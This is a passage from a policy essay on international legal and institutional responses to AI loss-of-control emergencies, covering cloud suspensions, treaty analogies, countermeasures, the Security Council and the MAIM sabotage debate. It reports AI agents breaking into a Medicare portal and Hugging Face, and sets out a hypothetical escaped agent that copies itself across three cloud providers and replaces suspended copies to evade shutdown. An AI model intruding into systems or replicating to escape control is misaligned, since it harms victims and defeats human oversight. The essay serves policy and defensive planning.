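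The protocol isn't in force either. It needs five ratifications, and by mid-November 2026, 52 countries had signed it but four had ratified it, according to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*. Costa Rica was the fourth, in April. The United States signed in May 2022, the day it opened for signature, but hasn't ratified it. Even if a fifth country ratified in December, the protocol wouldn't take effect until April 2027.

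The newer United Nations Convention against Cybercrime also provides for contacts available at all hours and quick preservation of data. It needs 40 ratifications and has three, though 95 countries have signed it, according to Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026).

### Gaps that RAND found

In their RAND study of July 2025, Somani and colleagues divided the response to a loss-of-control emergency into detection, escalation and containment. The study analyzed how well prepared governments and companies were. It appeared almost a year before the Hugging Face attack, which offers a partial check on its analysis.

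Somani and colleagues found no agreement on which abilities could lead to a loss of control, or on the best warning signs. Detection relies on tests before release and on the developers' own monitoring, with few outside checks, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Developers have no consistent approach to escalation. Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and malware detection essential for containment but possibly insufficient, and warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

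The Medicare breach supports the finding on detection, since OpenAI's own monitoring missed it. The events of 2026 provide less evidence about containment, because no agent in the known cases had a copy of its own weights elsewhere.

| Stage | What Somani and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|
| Detection | Agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, improve the tests, share information and track computing resources |
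| Escalation | Developers write escalation procedures and rehearse them. Governments consider compulsory reporting, protect whistleblowers and coordinate with one another |
| Containment | Developers prepare rapid and flexible measures, fund research into better ones and build validated safety cases. Governments help to protect model weights |

Protecting the weights is more important than its place in the list suggests, because it preserves the only way to stop an agent everywhere at once. The main recommendations also leave open who may order a cloud provider in another country to suspend a customer. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, China's own administration classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. However, a Chinese order has no force over a data centre in Frankfurt.

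### Three cloud providers and one night

Suppose an agent that nobody controls is running on a copy of an American developer's model. It has rented machines from three cloud providers, in São Paulo, Frankfurt and Tokyo, and runs a copy of itself with each. The three copies contact one another every ten minutes. If one stops responding, the others need about an hour to rent a replacement.

In this example, a hospital in Asunción finds at 10 p.m. on a Friday in November that it can't open its patient records. It is 2 a.m. on Saturday in Frankfurt and 10 a.m. in Tokyo. Paraguay, Brazil, Germany and Japan all belong to the Budapest Convention, and everyone who is called answers the phone.

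| Hour | Time in Asunción | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 p.m. | The hospital disconnects its network and calls Paraguay's cyber team |
| 1 | 11 p.m. | The team traces the intrusion to São Paulo. Paraguay's contact point asks Brazil's to have the data preserved |
| 2 | Midnight | The Brazilian provider finds the account and sees that it exchanges traffic with Frankfurt and Tokyo every ten minutes |
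| 3 | 1 a.m. | Brazil's contact point calls Germany's and Japan's, which alert the other two providers |
| 4 | 2 a.m. | The developer recognises the model from a digital fingerprint of its file and confirms that it cannot stop the copies |
| 5 | 3 a.m. | The providers copy the machines' disks as evidence. The governments agree on a minute to act |
| 6 | 4 a.m. | All three providers suspend the accounts at the same minute |
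| 7 | 5 a.m. | The providers look for new accounts with similar payment details or traffic |
| 8 onwards | Saturday morning | Response teams use the disks to find and warn other victims |

The hardest decision is whether the Brazilian provider should suspend the account at midnight or wait until four to act with the others. If it suspends the account at midnight, the other copies will notice within ten minutes, and by about ten past one they may have a replacement with a fourth provider that nobody is watching. If it waits, the agent has four more hours in any other network it has entered. The Emotet investigators could spend nearly two years preparing because they could tolerate the crimes in the meantime. In this case, the provider should suspend the account immediately if the agent is about to hurt someone, and otherwise wait for the others.

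Waiting helps only if the other providers are reliable. If each of three providers has a 90 per cent chance of acting at the agreed minute, independently of the others, the chance that all three do is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. With six providers, it falls to about 53 per cent. Practice runs could raise these odds more cheaply than new technology could.

The law could also delay a shutdown. The contact points can have data preserved, but the convention doesn't oblige them to order a suspension. Cloud providers can usually suspend a customer who breaks their terms of service, so the quickest way is to ask them. However, a provider that cuts off an innocent company may face a lawsuit, so a manager on the night shift may want to wait until lawyers are available.

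A pact could deal with this by having each party authorize one duty officer to order a suspension of up to 72 hours at another party's request. A court could review the order afterwards, and a provider that obeyed in good faith would not be liable. Governments would reasonably fear abuse, such as a request to take down a dissident's website under the pretext of an AI emergency. Each request should therefore list addresses and times that the provider can check against its own logs before acting.

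If Germany refused, Brazil and Japan could suspend their two accounts, but the copy in Frankfurt might replace both within a couple of hours. The other governments could block traffic from the German machines at their own networks, but to stop the machines, they would have to act in Germany without its consent.

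## Action without the host state's consent

A government may fail to stop a dangerous system on its territory because it is unable or unwilling to do so. Suppose the third copy were running in a small country whose only cyber unit was busy, instead of in Frankfurt. That government could invite Brazilian specialists to switch the machines off, and its invitation would make their action lawful. A pact could collect such permissions in advance, so that responders would not have to reach a minister in the middle of the night.

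Germany has capable police, so if it didn't act, it would probably have chosen not to. It might doubt Brazil's evidence, worry about other customers on the same machines or want to protect a company. In an extreme case, Germany's own intelligence service might be using the agent.

### The Torrey Canyon and the high seas

On 18 March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran onto a reef between Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly with about 119,000 tons of crude oil. The wreck lay in international waters, where normally only the state that registers a ship, its flag state, has authority over it. Britain first let a salvage company try to refloat the tanker. When the ship broke up, British aircraft bombed it to burn the remaining oil. No government protested, but the legal basis for the bombing was unclear.

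Two years later, governments settled the question with the *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* (the Intervention Convention), which lets a coastal state act against a private ship under another state's flag without that state's consent. According to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the convention entered into force in 1975, and a 1973 protocol extended it to other harmful substances, mainly chemicals.

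| Subject | Intervention Convention | Possible version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | After an accident, pollution poses a "grave and imminent danger" to the coast or to interests such as fishing and public health, and major harm is likely | An agent is causing severe harm or is about to |
| Consultation | The coastal state first consults the flag state and other affected states, and notifies the owners. It may ask independent experts from an agreed list | The affected state calls the host states, the developer and the cloud provider, and may ask experts from AI safety institutes |
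| Extreme urgency | The coastal state may act without consultation, but must report its measures without delay | The same |
| Proportionality | Measures go no further than reasonably necessary and end when the danger does | The affected state pauses the agent's machines and leaves the rest of the data centre running |
| Compensation | The coastal state pays for damage from measures that went too far | The affected state pays customers whose services it interrupted needlessly |
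| Disputes | Conciliation, then arbitration, if either side requests it | The same |
| Exemptions | Warships and other state ships on non-commercial service | Military and other government systems |

To judge proportionality, a government must consider how likely and how large the damage would be if it did nothing, how likely the measure is to work, and what harm the measure would do. Suppose the Frankfurt copy has a 50 per cent chance of causing €40 million of damage, and pausing its machines would cost other customers €2 million. If the pause were certain to work, it would prevent €20 million of expected damage. But if the copies in São Paulo and Tokyo were still running and could replace the Frankfurt copy within an hour, the pause might have a 5 per cent chance of working and prevent only €1 million of expected damage. The pause would therefore be proportionate only if Brazil and Japan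 suspended their copies at the same time.

The convention applies only on the high seas, so it gives a coastal state no right to enter another state's port. Computing has almost no equivalent of the high seas, because nearly every server, router and cable landing is on some state's territory. Even an agent whose developer and operator are unknown runs on a machine in some country, though it may otherwise resemble a ship without a flag.

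Orbit is the nearest match because no state owns it, and the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, much as a flag state does over a ship. Companies have begun to test AI chips on satellites, and a treaty for orbiting data centres could borrow heavily from the 1969 text. A treaty covering servers on land would require states to accept a much deeper intrusion than flag states did.

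### What general international law allows

Even without a special treaty, governments can always respond with retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act such as blocking traffic from the Frankfurt machines. *The plea of necessity* describes retorsion as the usual response to hostile cyber operations. If the German cloud provider also does business in Brazil, Brazil could threaten to close its market to the company, which might work faster than pressuring the German government.

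Stronger measures need a legal basis. The conditions for countermeasures and necessity in the table come from the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which the International Law Commission wrote.

| Legal basis | Conditions | If the host state cannot stop the system | If it will not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due diligence: a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights | The host state knows of the harm and could take reasonable steps against it | No breach if it tries | Breach, if the duty applies online |
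| Countermeasures: an injured state breaks an obligation of its own to make a lawbreaking state comply | The injured state first asks for compliance. It also gives notice and offers talks, unless it must act urgently to preserve its rights. The measure is proportionate, uses no force, is reversible where possible and ends when the other state complies | Not available | Available |
| Necessity: an emergency excuses an otherwise unlawful act | The act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It does not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or the international community, and the acting state did not contribute to the emergency | Possible | Possible |
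| Self-defence | An armed attack has occurred, and the response is necessary and proportionate | Rarely available | Rarely available |
| Security Council measures | The Council finds a threat to peace, at least nine of its 15 members vote in favour, and no permanent member votes against | Possible | Possible, unless a permanent member protects the host |

Due diligence requires a state to make an effort, but not to succeed. Germany would break this duty if it received convincing evidence about the Frankfurt machines and did nothing, although governments disagree about whether the duty binds them online. Germany accepts that it does, while Britain has argued that state practice does not yet establish a specific due diligence duty for cyberspace. A 2021 United Nations compendium of national views records that states still need to develop "further common understandings" of how international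 law applies in this field.

Suppose an AI agent that nobody controls is harming Paraguay from a server in Frankfurt. Paraguay may take countermeasures against Germany only if Germany has committed a wrongful act. The agent does not act for Germany, so the only wrongful act would be Germany's failure to stop it. Even then, Paraguay may lack the skills to reach the server, and governments disagree about whether a third country such as Brazil may take countermeasures on its behalf. Pausing the server would be easier to justify than wiping it, because Paraguay could reverse the pause once Germany cooperated.

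A state can plead necessity even if no one has broken the law. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, part of a guide to cyber law from a NATO-accredited research centre, explains that when private actors caused the danger, a state can invoke necessity without attributing the danger to another state. The plea could therefore cover both kinds of host state. In 2021 Germany said that necessity allows a state to run "active counter-operations" in narrow circumstances. If another state paused machines in Frankfurt, Germany could hardly reject the principle, but it could dispute the facts.

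The hardest condition to meet is that the act must be the only way to deal with the peril. A single hospital can usually disconnect its network and use paper records, so the plea of necessity would probably fail for the hospital in Asunción. It would be stronger if the agent were attacking dozens of hospitals and a power grid that engineers could not safely take offline. The Czech position of 2024 allows the plea only in exceptional cases, where the peril is clearly established and there is no other real way to deal with it. In 1997 the International Court of Justice applied a similarly strict test when it rejected Hungary's plea over a dam project on the Danube, because the dangers were uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with them.

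The condition about contributing to the emergency could exclude the state best able to act. If the agent runs on weights stolen from an American developer, the United States probably has more technical knowledge of it than any other government. But Germany could argue that lax American security rules contributed to the theft, and that the United States therefore could not plead necessity.

Self-defence would rarely justify acting without the host state's consent. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* accepts that a private group's cyber operation can amount to an armed attack but finds that most operations fall below that threshold. An AI agent that caused deaths on a large scale might reach it, though lawyers would dispute whether a system without a human attacker can commit an armed attack.

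In practice, governments may tolerate a small intrusion that helps the owners of the affected computers. In 2019 French gendarmes took over a server in France that controlled the Retadup botnet and used it to delete the malware from more than 850,000 infected computers, most of them in Latin America. No government is known to have protested, but none had refused permission beforehand, so the case offers only limited support for acting against a host state's wishes.

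### The Security Council

The UN Security Council could settle the legal question by deciding that the agent threatens international peace. It could then order Germany to suspend the machines, or order other states to cut communications with them. The Council unanimously declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security in September 2014, so the threat need not come from an army. The Council can also act fast when its members agree. It adopted a resolution on the 11 September 2001 attacks the day after they happened.

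But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such an order. A party to a dispute must abstain from some votes on its peaceful settlement, but not from votes on binding measures against a threat to peace. The United States could therefore veto an order to shut down servers in Oregon, and China could veto one for servers in Guizhou. Even without a veto, a disagreement between the two can delay a resolution for months. The Council adopted its first resolution on COVID-19 only on 1 July 2020, largely because Washington and Beijing disagreed over a reference to the World Health Organization.

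The Council could be useful against a host state with no veto and no powerful protector, but it would be least useful against the United States and China.

### The case for mutual sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that states should threaten to act before a dangerous system exists. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might corrupt its training, attack its computers or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. Each state would expect this and so hesitate to start such a project.

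Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a rival state would have reason to stop an advanced AI project whether or not its builders kept control of the system. If they kept control, they might develop weapons that cancelled the rival's nuclear deterrent, and nothing would hold them to a promise of peaceful use. If they lost control, the system would threaten both the rival and the builders' own allies. Rivals also have the means to interfere, because advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily, and security at most laboratories is lax.

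Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) think governments will consider sabotaging rivals' AI projects even if nobody adopts a doctrine, so the choice is whether they do so predictably. Under MAIM, governments would explain in advance how they would escalate, let rivals see more of what happens in their data centres and place those centres far from cities. One proposed red line is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would also give wary governments a reason to accept verification they might otherwise refuse.

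This is a strong argument that the danger of sabotage already exists, but a weaker one for announcing a policy of sabotage, because the announcement would also change how rivals behave.

### Escalation, detection and blame

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also fears that each would watch the other so nervously that a misunderstanding could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

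Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates these tensions. Under MAIM, states would begin with small acts of sabotage to signal their concern, and would avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. A state that hardened its project this way and refused to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

The advice against hardening conflicts with the need to protect model weights, since a laboratory left vulnerable to Chinese sabotage may also be vulnerable to criminals. Some defences protect the weights without shielding the data centre from attack, but many do both.

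Dangerous AI projects are also hard to detect. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that spies can count chips and data centres more easily than they can spot a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed far less infrastructure than rival American models. A government might therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one, and fear of being attacked first could push both sides to strike early.

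Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger in any AI race, with or without MAIM, and that more transparency would help. They add that most projections allow months or years between the start of recursion and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. But that transparency depends largely on inspections that the United States and China have not agreed to.

They also discuss an objection by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney that a victim may not know who attacked it. They answer that MAIM does not rely on retaliation, so sabotage can stop a project, and the prospect of it can deter one, even if nobody identifies the saboteur. They are right about the effect on the project, but the victim still has to decide whom to blame. If a training cluster in Nevada failed, Washington might accuse China when the culprit was Russia or an escaped agent. OpenAI's agents broke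 into Hugging Face without any government's involvement. If they had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, the intrusion could have looked just like the sabotage that Beijing would expect under MAIM.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, assuming the United States is the leading developer. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if America alone had superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that, if so, Chinese sabotage would delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that, if that happened, the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these personal judgements give about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM would stop a dangerous project.

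Mazarr would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and protect themselves mainly through resilience, such as better cybersecurity and dispersed data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience rather than on slowing AI development. These plans would lower the risk of war, but they would not stop an agent already running on a foreign server. MAIM would not stop one in most cases either, because an escaped agent may need only one rented machine, whereas a huge training project needs a data centre that missiles can hit.

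### Terms that a pact could set

A pact would not replace action without consent, since a government whose hospitals are failing may act whatever it has signed. But it could make such action rarer and less dangerous by setting terms beforehand, as the Intervention Convention did. For commercial servers, the parties might agree on this procedure:

1. The affected state sends the host state the addresses, times and evidence that the cloud provider needs to find the agent.
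2. The host state has six hours to suspend the machines or explain why it won't, and less if lives are in immediate danger.
3. If it does neither, or if experts from third countries reject its explanation, the affected state may pause the named machines remotely. It may not delete data or use physical force.
4. A state without the necessary skills may ask another party to act for it.
5. The acting state reports what it did at once, pays for any excessive damage and accepts arbitration.

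The parties would consent in advance, so a later refusal by the host would not make the pause unlawful. Brazil, Germany and Japan might accept this because each could be the host in one emergency and the victim in another. The United States and China almost certainly would not let each other's agencies into their commercial data centres, and every government would want to exempt its military systems.

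Washington and Beijing could start with a narrower promise not to sabotage a project while its host state is responding to an incident it has reported. Under MAIM, a government that reported a loss of control through the new AI channel would be telling its rival that a project it hosts had become dangerous, and perhaps where to strike, so without some protection it would have good reason not to report it.

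## Do the nuclear and pandemic models carry over to AI?

Neither the nuclear conventions of 1986 nor the International Health Regulations require a government to let foreigners switch off machines on its territory. An AI pact might need such a rule, so it would ask more of governments than the agreements it copies. The case for making one anyway, by comparison with reactors and epidemics, has five premises:

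1. An AI system can do serious harm in countries other than its host state.
2. No state can handle the worst cases alone.
3. States can learn of an emergency in time to limit the harm.
4. States can direct the companies that hold the systems and the records.
5. States gain more from sharing warnings, evidence and help than they lose in advantage over their rivals.

If all five hold, states should agree in advance on who warns, helps, investigates and acts.

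### How serious, and for whom

The AI agents of 2026 crossed borders but did little damage, whereas fallout from Chernobyl led governments across Europe to restrict sales of milk and vegetables. Someone could accept every fact about the Medicare breach and still doubt that AI will cause an emergency on Chernobyl's scale. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a Federation of American Scientists briefing for policymakers, describes three views behind such disagreements. Some people think current capabilities are overrated and will stay limited. Others see AI as a powerful but "normal" technology that institutions will absorb over decades. A third group fears that people will lose control of systems far more capable than they are.

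A pact could be worth having even if the third group is wrong, because its permanent parts are cheap. Suppose its contact points, exercises and small staff cost €50 million a year and would prevent 5 per cent of the damage in a €100 billion emergency. The pact would then save €5 billion each time and pay for itself if such an emergency happened more than once a century. These figures are invented, and nobody has the data to replace them. But a government would have to be very confident that AI is mostly hype to reject the pact because of its cost.

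A state can handle most incidents alone, as Australia could in repairing its own portal, and a pact should leave such cases to national authorities. Poor countries are much more likely to need help. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cites a count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. Rich countries also need help when the machines are abroad, because their teams can't lawfully switch off a server in another jurisdiction.

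### Speed, attribution and false alarms

An AI agent needed about an hour to break into the Medicare portal. By contrast, the alarm at Forsmark sounded two days after the explosion at Chernobyl, and weeks passed between the first cases in Wuhan and the first confirmed case abroad. A duty to warn looks pointless if an agent can finish its work before a duty officer has read the notice.

However, the danger usually lasts longer than the break-in. For almost three months, the people who could have fixed the portal did not know about its flaw, and the attack on Hugging Face went on for several days. A warning within a day would have helped in both cases, but it would help much less against an agent that copies itself to new machines within minutes. Governments would need to have authorised measures against such an agent beforehand, such as allowing a duty officer to order a short suspension.

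Speed also makes it harder to learn from experience. Nuclear and health officials built up their procedures over decades of smaller accidents and outbreaks. Mengesha argues that AI governance cannot count on this, because the harm may be greater and the time to respond shorter. He adds that AI incidents lack the clear categories that let officials standardise their response to a reactor accident or a disease. For example, if a cyberattack disabled the safety controls of a biology laboratory, it is unclear which agency should respond.

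Attribution is another weak point in the comparison, since an AI agent may have no known location, unlike a reactor. But the health regulations don't require a government to know the cause of an outbreak before reporting it, and an AI pact needn't either. The affected state could send the traces it has found to every party, and each party could have its developers and cloud providers search their records within a day. This would fail if someone were running a model with public weights on their own machines, because no company would have records to search. It would also be hard to tell whether a party that reported finding nothing was being honest.

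The same shortage of independent evidence makes false alarms more damaging. Neighbouring countries can measure radiation for themselves, and any well-equipped laboratory with a sample can sequence a virus, but perhaps only the developer can show that a suspicious AI agent is harmless. If governments have 20 false alarms a year and clear each in two days, they are on alert for at most 40 days. If each takes two weeks, the total could reach 280 days, and officials would soon stop treating alerts as urgent. A deadline for the developer's answer would therefore do more to keep the system credible than a slightly better trigger.

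### Can governments direct the companies?

The Federation of American Scientists points out that nuclear weapons and the internet began inside governments, while private companies play a much larger part in AI. Private ownership alone does not rule out a pact. Companies own many reactors and most airlines, but governments can still carry out treaties about both because operators need a licence, which gives officials access to records and the power to order a halt.

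Few governments have a comparable hold over AI developers. In September, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that frontier AI should be licensed, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). Without licensing or something similar, a government that joins a pact promises things that only a company can deliver, and the company's goodwill may not be enough. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at the Geneva Graduate Institute, surveyed experts on how the various actors in AI governance perform. Companies came last, mainly because of concerns about profit motives, transparency and accountability.

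Small countries may have to control AI through purchase contracts instead of licences. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants contracts to give her government the right to switch off any AI it buys, and wants a laboratory to pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. That right would work for a chatbot in a Barbadian ministry, but it would not have stopped the Medicare agent, because Australia had never bought it.

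### Secrets and recklessness

Reporting a reactor leak tells rivals little they can use, but reporting an AI incident may reveal what an unreleased model can do. The country with the best models has the most to lose from sharing this information, so the United States has more reason than most countries to reject the fifth premise.

Yet the Soviet Union and the United States both signed the nuclear notification convention during the Cold War. It helped that the convention left out weapons and asked for facts about an accident rather than reactor designs. The experts whom Ebner and colleagues consulted expect near-term cooperation to be easiest on incident reporting, shared categories of risk and capacity-building, because none of these requires disclosing sensitive details or giving access to computing power. The fifth premise therefore seems sound for short warnings and answers about a victim's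 own systems, but it is doubtful for full logs and probably false for model weights.

Even if all five premises are true, a pact might encourage reckless development, because companies and governments would expect others to contain their failures. Suppose a pact cuts the damage from each emergency by 30 per cent. If developers then take more risks and emergencies become more than 43 per cent more frequent, total damage would be higher than without the pact (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43).

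This worry is more serious for AI than for nuclear power. A company that lets a reactor melt down loses the reactor, however much foreign help arrives, while an AI developer may lose very little when its agent damages hospitals abroad. Mottley's demand that laboratories pay is a sensible answer because it would make carelessness expensive. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres similarly argues that aviation and nuclear energy earned trust because governments held their makers to account. Nobody has measured how much a pact would change developers' behaviour, but they would probably be less tempted to be careless if the pact left them liable for the damage.

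### Five designs

People who want governments to prepare for AI emergencies disagree about where to begin.

| Design | The case for it | What it lacks in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| A global treaty or UN framework | The harm can reach any country, so every country needs a say, and a gap in one country's rules endangers the rest | Speed, and a way to bind a powerful state that stays out |
| A technical network of AI safety institutes | Governments trust evidence they can check, and specialists can agree on tests and terms before politicians agree on rules | Authority to order anything |
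| A US–China core | Most leading developers are in two countries, so two governments could cover most of the danger | Any duty towards the other affected states |
| A code among companies | Developers hold the logs and can stop a model within minutes | Anyone who can compel a company that breaks the code |
| National preparedness first | A government that cannot investigate or contain an incident at home has little use for a treaty | Reach beyond the border |

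The fullest version of the UN design is in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led the group that produced it. The report recommends a UN platform mandated by the General Assembly, and international conventions that would gradually create obligations for states. Its case rests partly on representation, since 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none of the seven main recent AI governance initiatives and only seven took part in all of them.

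For emergencies, the group wants a mechanism that could quickly suspend hazardous research, restrict flows of money and technology, and halt dangerous deployments. It cites the emergency committee under WHO's health regulations as the relevant experience. But in an emergency WHO can only recommend measures and cannot close an airport or a laboratory. The powers the group describes are closer to those of the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. The emergency mechanism illustrates the group's own warning that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models".

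Supporters of a technical network have more modest aims. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records a panel in New Delhi in February. Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, argued that inclusion and objective evidence build trust, and called coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most important safety infrastructure. Sharing information about failures and near misses might later grow into an international incident response centre. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, gave an example from aviation. Officials needed extensive tests of the turbulence an Airbus A380 leaves before they could decide how far behind it other aircraft should stay. Her example supports testing before regulation, but it also shows that this process can be slow.

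The concentration of the industry supports the idea of a US–China core. The investor Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, took a different view on the same panel. He said the rest of the world has more people and economic power than the leading AI countries, and could use this advantage if its governments understood the danger.

Companies already have the beginnings of a code. Cormann said that 25 organisations in nine countries had reported on their practices under the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process. Developers also promise, in their own safety policies, to take stronger precautions at set thresholds. However, Mengesha and colleagues note that these thresholds differ considerably between companies, that outsiders cannot reliably tell when a company has crossed one, and that competition tends to override voluntary restraint.

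The Federation of American Scientists puts national capacity first. In its briefing, it writes of its other recommendations that "none of what follows works without baseline capacity," and it asks for technical evaluators, reserve staff for crises and better coordination between agencies. This is hard to dispute, because the news of the Medicare breach stayed inside a capable government for nine days. But if every country finished its own preparations before talking to the others, Brazil and Germany might discover during an emergency that their rules for suspending a cloud customer were incompatible.

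### Plans that everyone files in advance

Mengesha's Scenario Response Registry, a registry of planned responses, is meant to expose such conflicts. It would cover failures that have not happened yet as well as the known hazards listed in ordinary risk registers. An independent technical panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. All plans would come in a standard, dated form, so the authority in charge could compare them and look for gaps, duplicated work and steps that one participant must take before another can act.

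In the case of the agent with copies in São Paulo, Frankfurt and Tokyo, the Brazilian provider's plan might require suspending the account at once, while the German provider's plan requires waiting for a court order. The suspension in São Paulo would then alert the other copies before the German provider could act. Anyone who read both plans would see the conflict, and the two providers could settle it in an afternoon if they knew about it in advance.

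Companies have reasons not to disclose their plans, since vague intentions leave them free to bargain with regulators and change their minds. Mengesha would reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or the right to bid for government contracts. The scenarios could be public, while only the authority and the participants who need the plans would see them. He thinks transparency may improve coordination considerably, even without legal commitments.

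The registry seems the most practical of these proposals, though a filed plan may be a poor guide to what a frightened manager will do in an emergency. Exercises would help test this. The registry also needs a public authority that all participants trust, and none exists for American and Chinese companies together. Each government could start with its own registry and exchange summaries with the others.

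### What the capability pilot found

The best argument for preparing together would be evidence that joint action helps in many different emergencies. Mengesha and colleagues looked for such evidence in the summer of 2026. Britain's pandemic planning had already shown how preparing for a particular scenario can fail. An influenza pandemic was at the top of the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms, so they were of little use against COVID-19. The team therefore tried to identify what a government should be able to do whichever scenario occurs.

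The scenarios were deliberately varied and covered loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Those for loss of control, for example, differed in whether few or many actors had the AI, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had begun to improve itself, which gives eight combinations. Each capability was then assessed on whether the scenario required it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work and what harm using it would do.

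Joint international action ranked near the top under most decision rules. If that finding holds, governments could start building joint capacity before agreeing on which danger worries them most. The need to prepare was greatest for loss of control, where the gap between what the scenarios required and what governments could improvise was 62 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for cyberattacks.

The team holds the ranking loosely, with good reason:

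- They left 52 of the 65 capabilities unrated, and any of those might outrank joint action.
- They gave the ratings themselves, without a panel of outside experts.
- Governments have never used many of these capabilities, so the ratings for those are informed guesses.
- The choice of scenarios affects the result, and another team would have chosen differently. The paper itself counts 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another.
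- Only seven scenarios were existential, which makes the worst-case ranking especially thin.

The pilot shows that a small team can carry out this kind of exercise, but it is weak evidence that joint action belongs near the top. A government could test the result by having its own experts rate all 65 capabilities without seeing the pilot's scores.

### Must a pact wait for a disaster?

Governments adopted the two nuclear conventions five months after the Chernobyl explosion, which suggests that states may sign such agreements only after a disaster. Mengesha and colleagues cite Chatham House for a similar pattern in the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, when people built response networks while the crisis was under way.

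The nuclear conventions were adopted five months after Chernobyl, and that speed is also evidence for preparing early. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, experts at the IAEA worked on guidelines for assistance and notification, and both sets were ready by early 1985. The guidelines were voluntary, so they did not require the Soviet Union to warn Sweden. But government experts could work from them when they met in Vienna in July 1986, and they finished drafts of both conventions in about four weeks. A disaster can make governments willing to sign an agreement, but they still have to write the text and settle who pays. COVID-19 killed far more people than Chernobyl, yet governments took more than five years to adopt the Pandemic Agreement, and its annex is still unfinished.

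States sometimes agree on a framework before they see the damage. They adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole. The convention set no limits on harmful chemicals until the Montreal Protocol added them in 1987, when the evidence was much stronger. States might likewise begin an AI pact with contact points and definitions, and later add duties to stop a system.

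Delay could also do more harm in an AI emergency. After Chernobyl, other reactors of the same design stayed where they were while diplomats negotiated. If an AI emergency involved stolen model weights, a five-month delay would give anyone who had them time to make and spread as many copies as they liked.

Political attention to AI is growing. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly in September, compared with three in 2017. But the most powerful governments disagree. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that the United States rejected international controls on AI at the Security Council meeting that month, while China called for shared global governance. Two days later, the United States announced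 its incident channel with Beijing, so it evidently objects more to controls than to communication.

The European Commission has gone further than Washington. Head Topics reports that it and 32 states signed a call by Norway and Finland for the control of frontier models. France has its own initiative, the Paris Call for AI Security, signed by 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. In dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, President Emmanuel Macron argues that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain market access. This requirement would give the Paris Call some of the force that kept the 737 MAX grounded.

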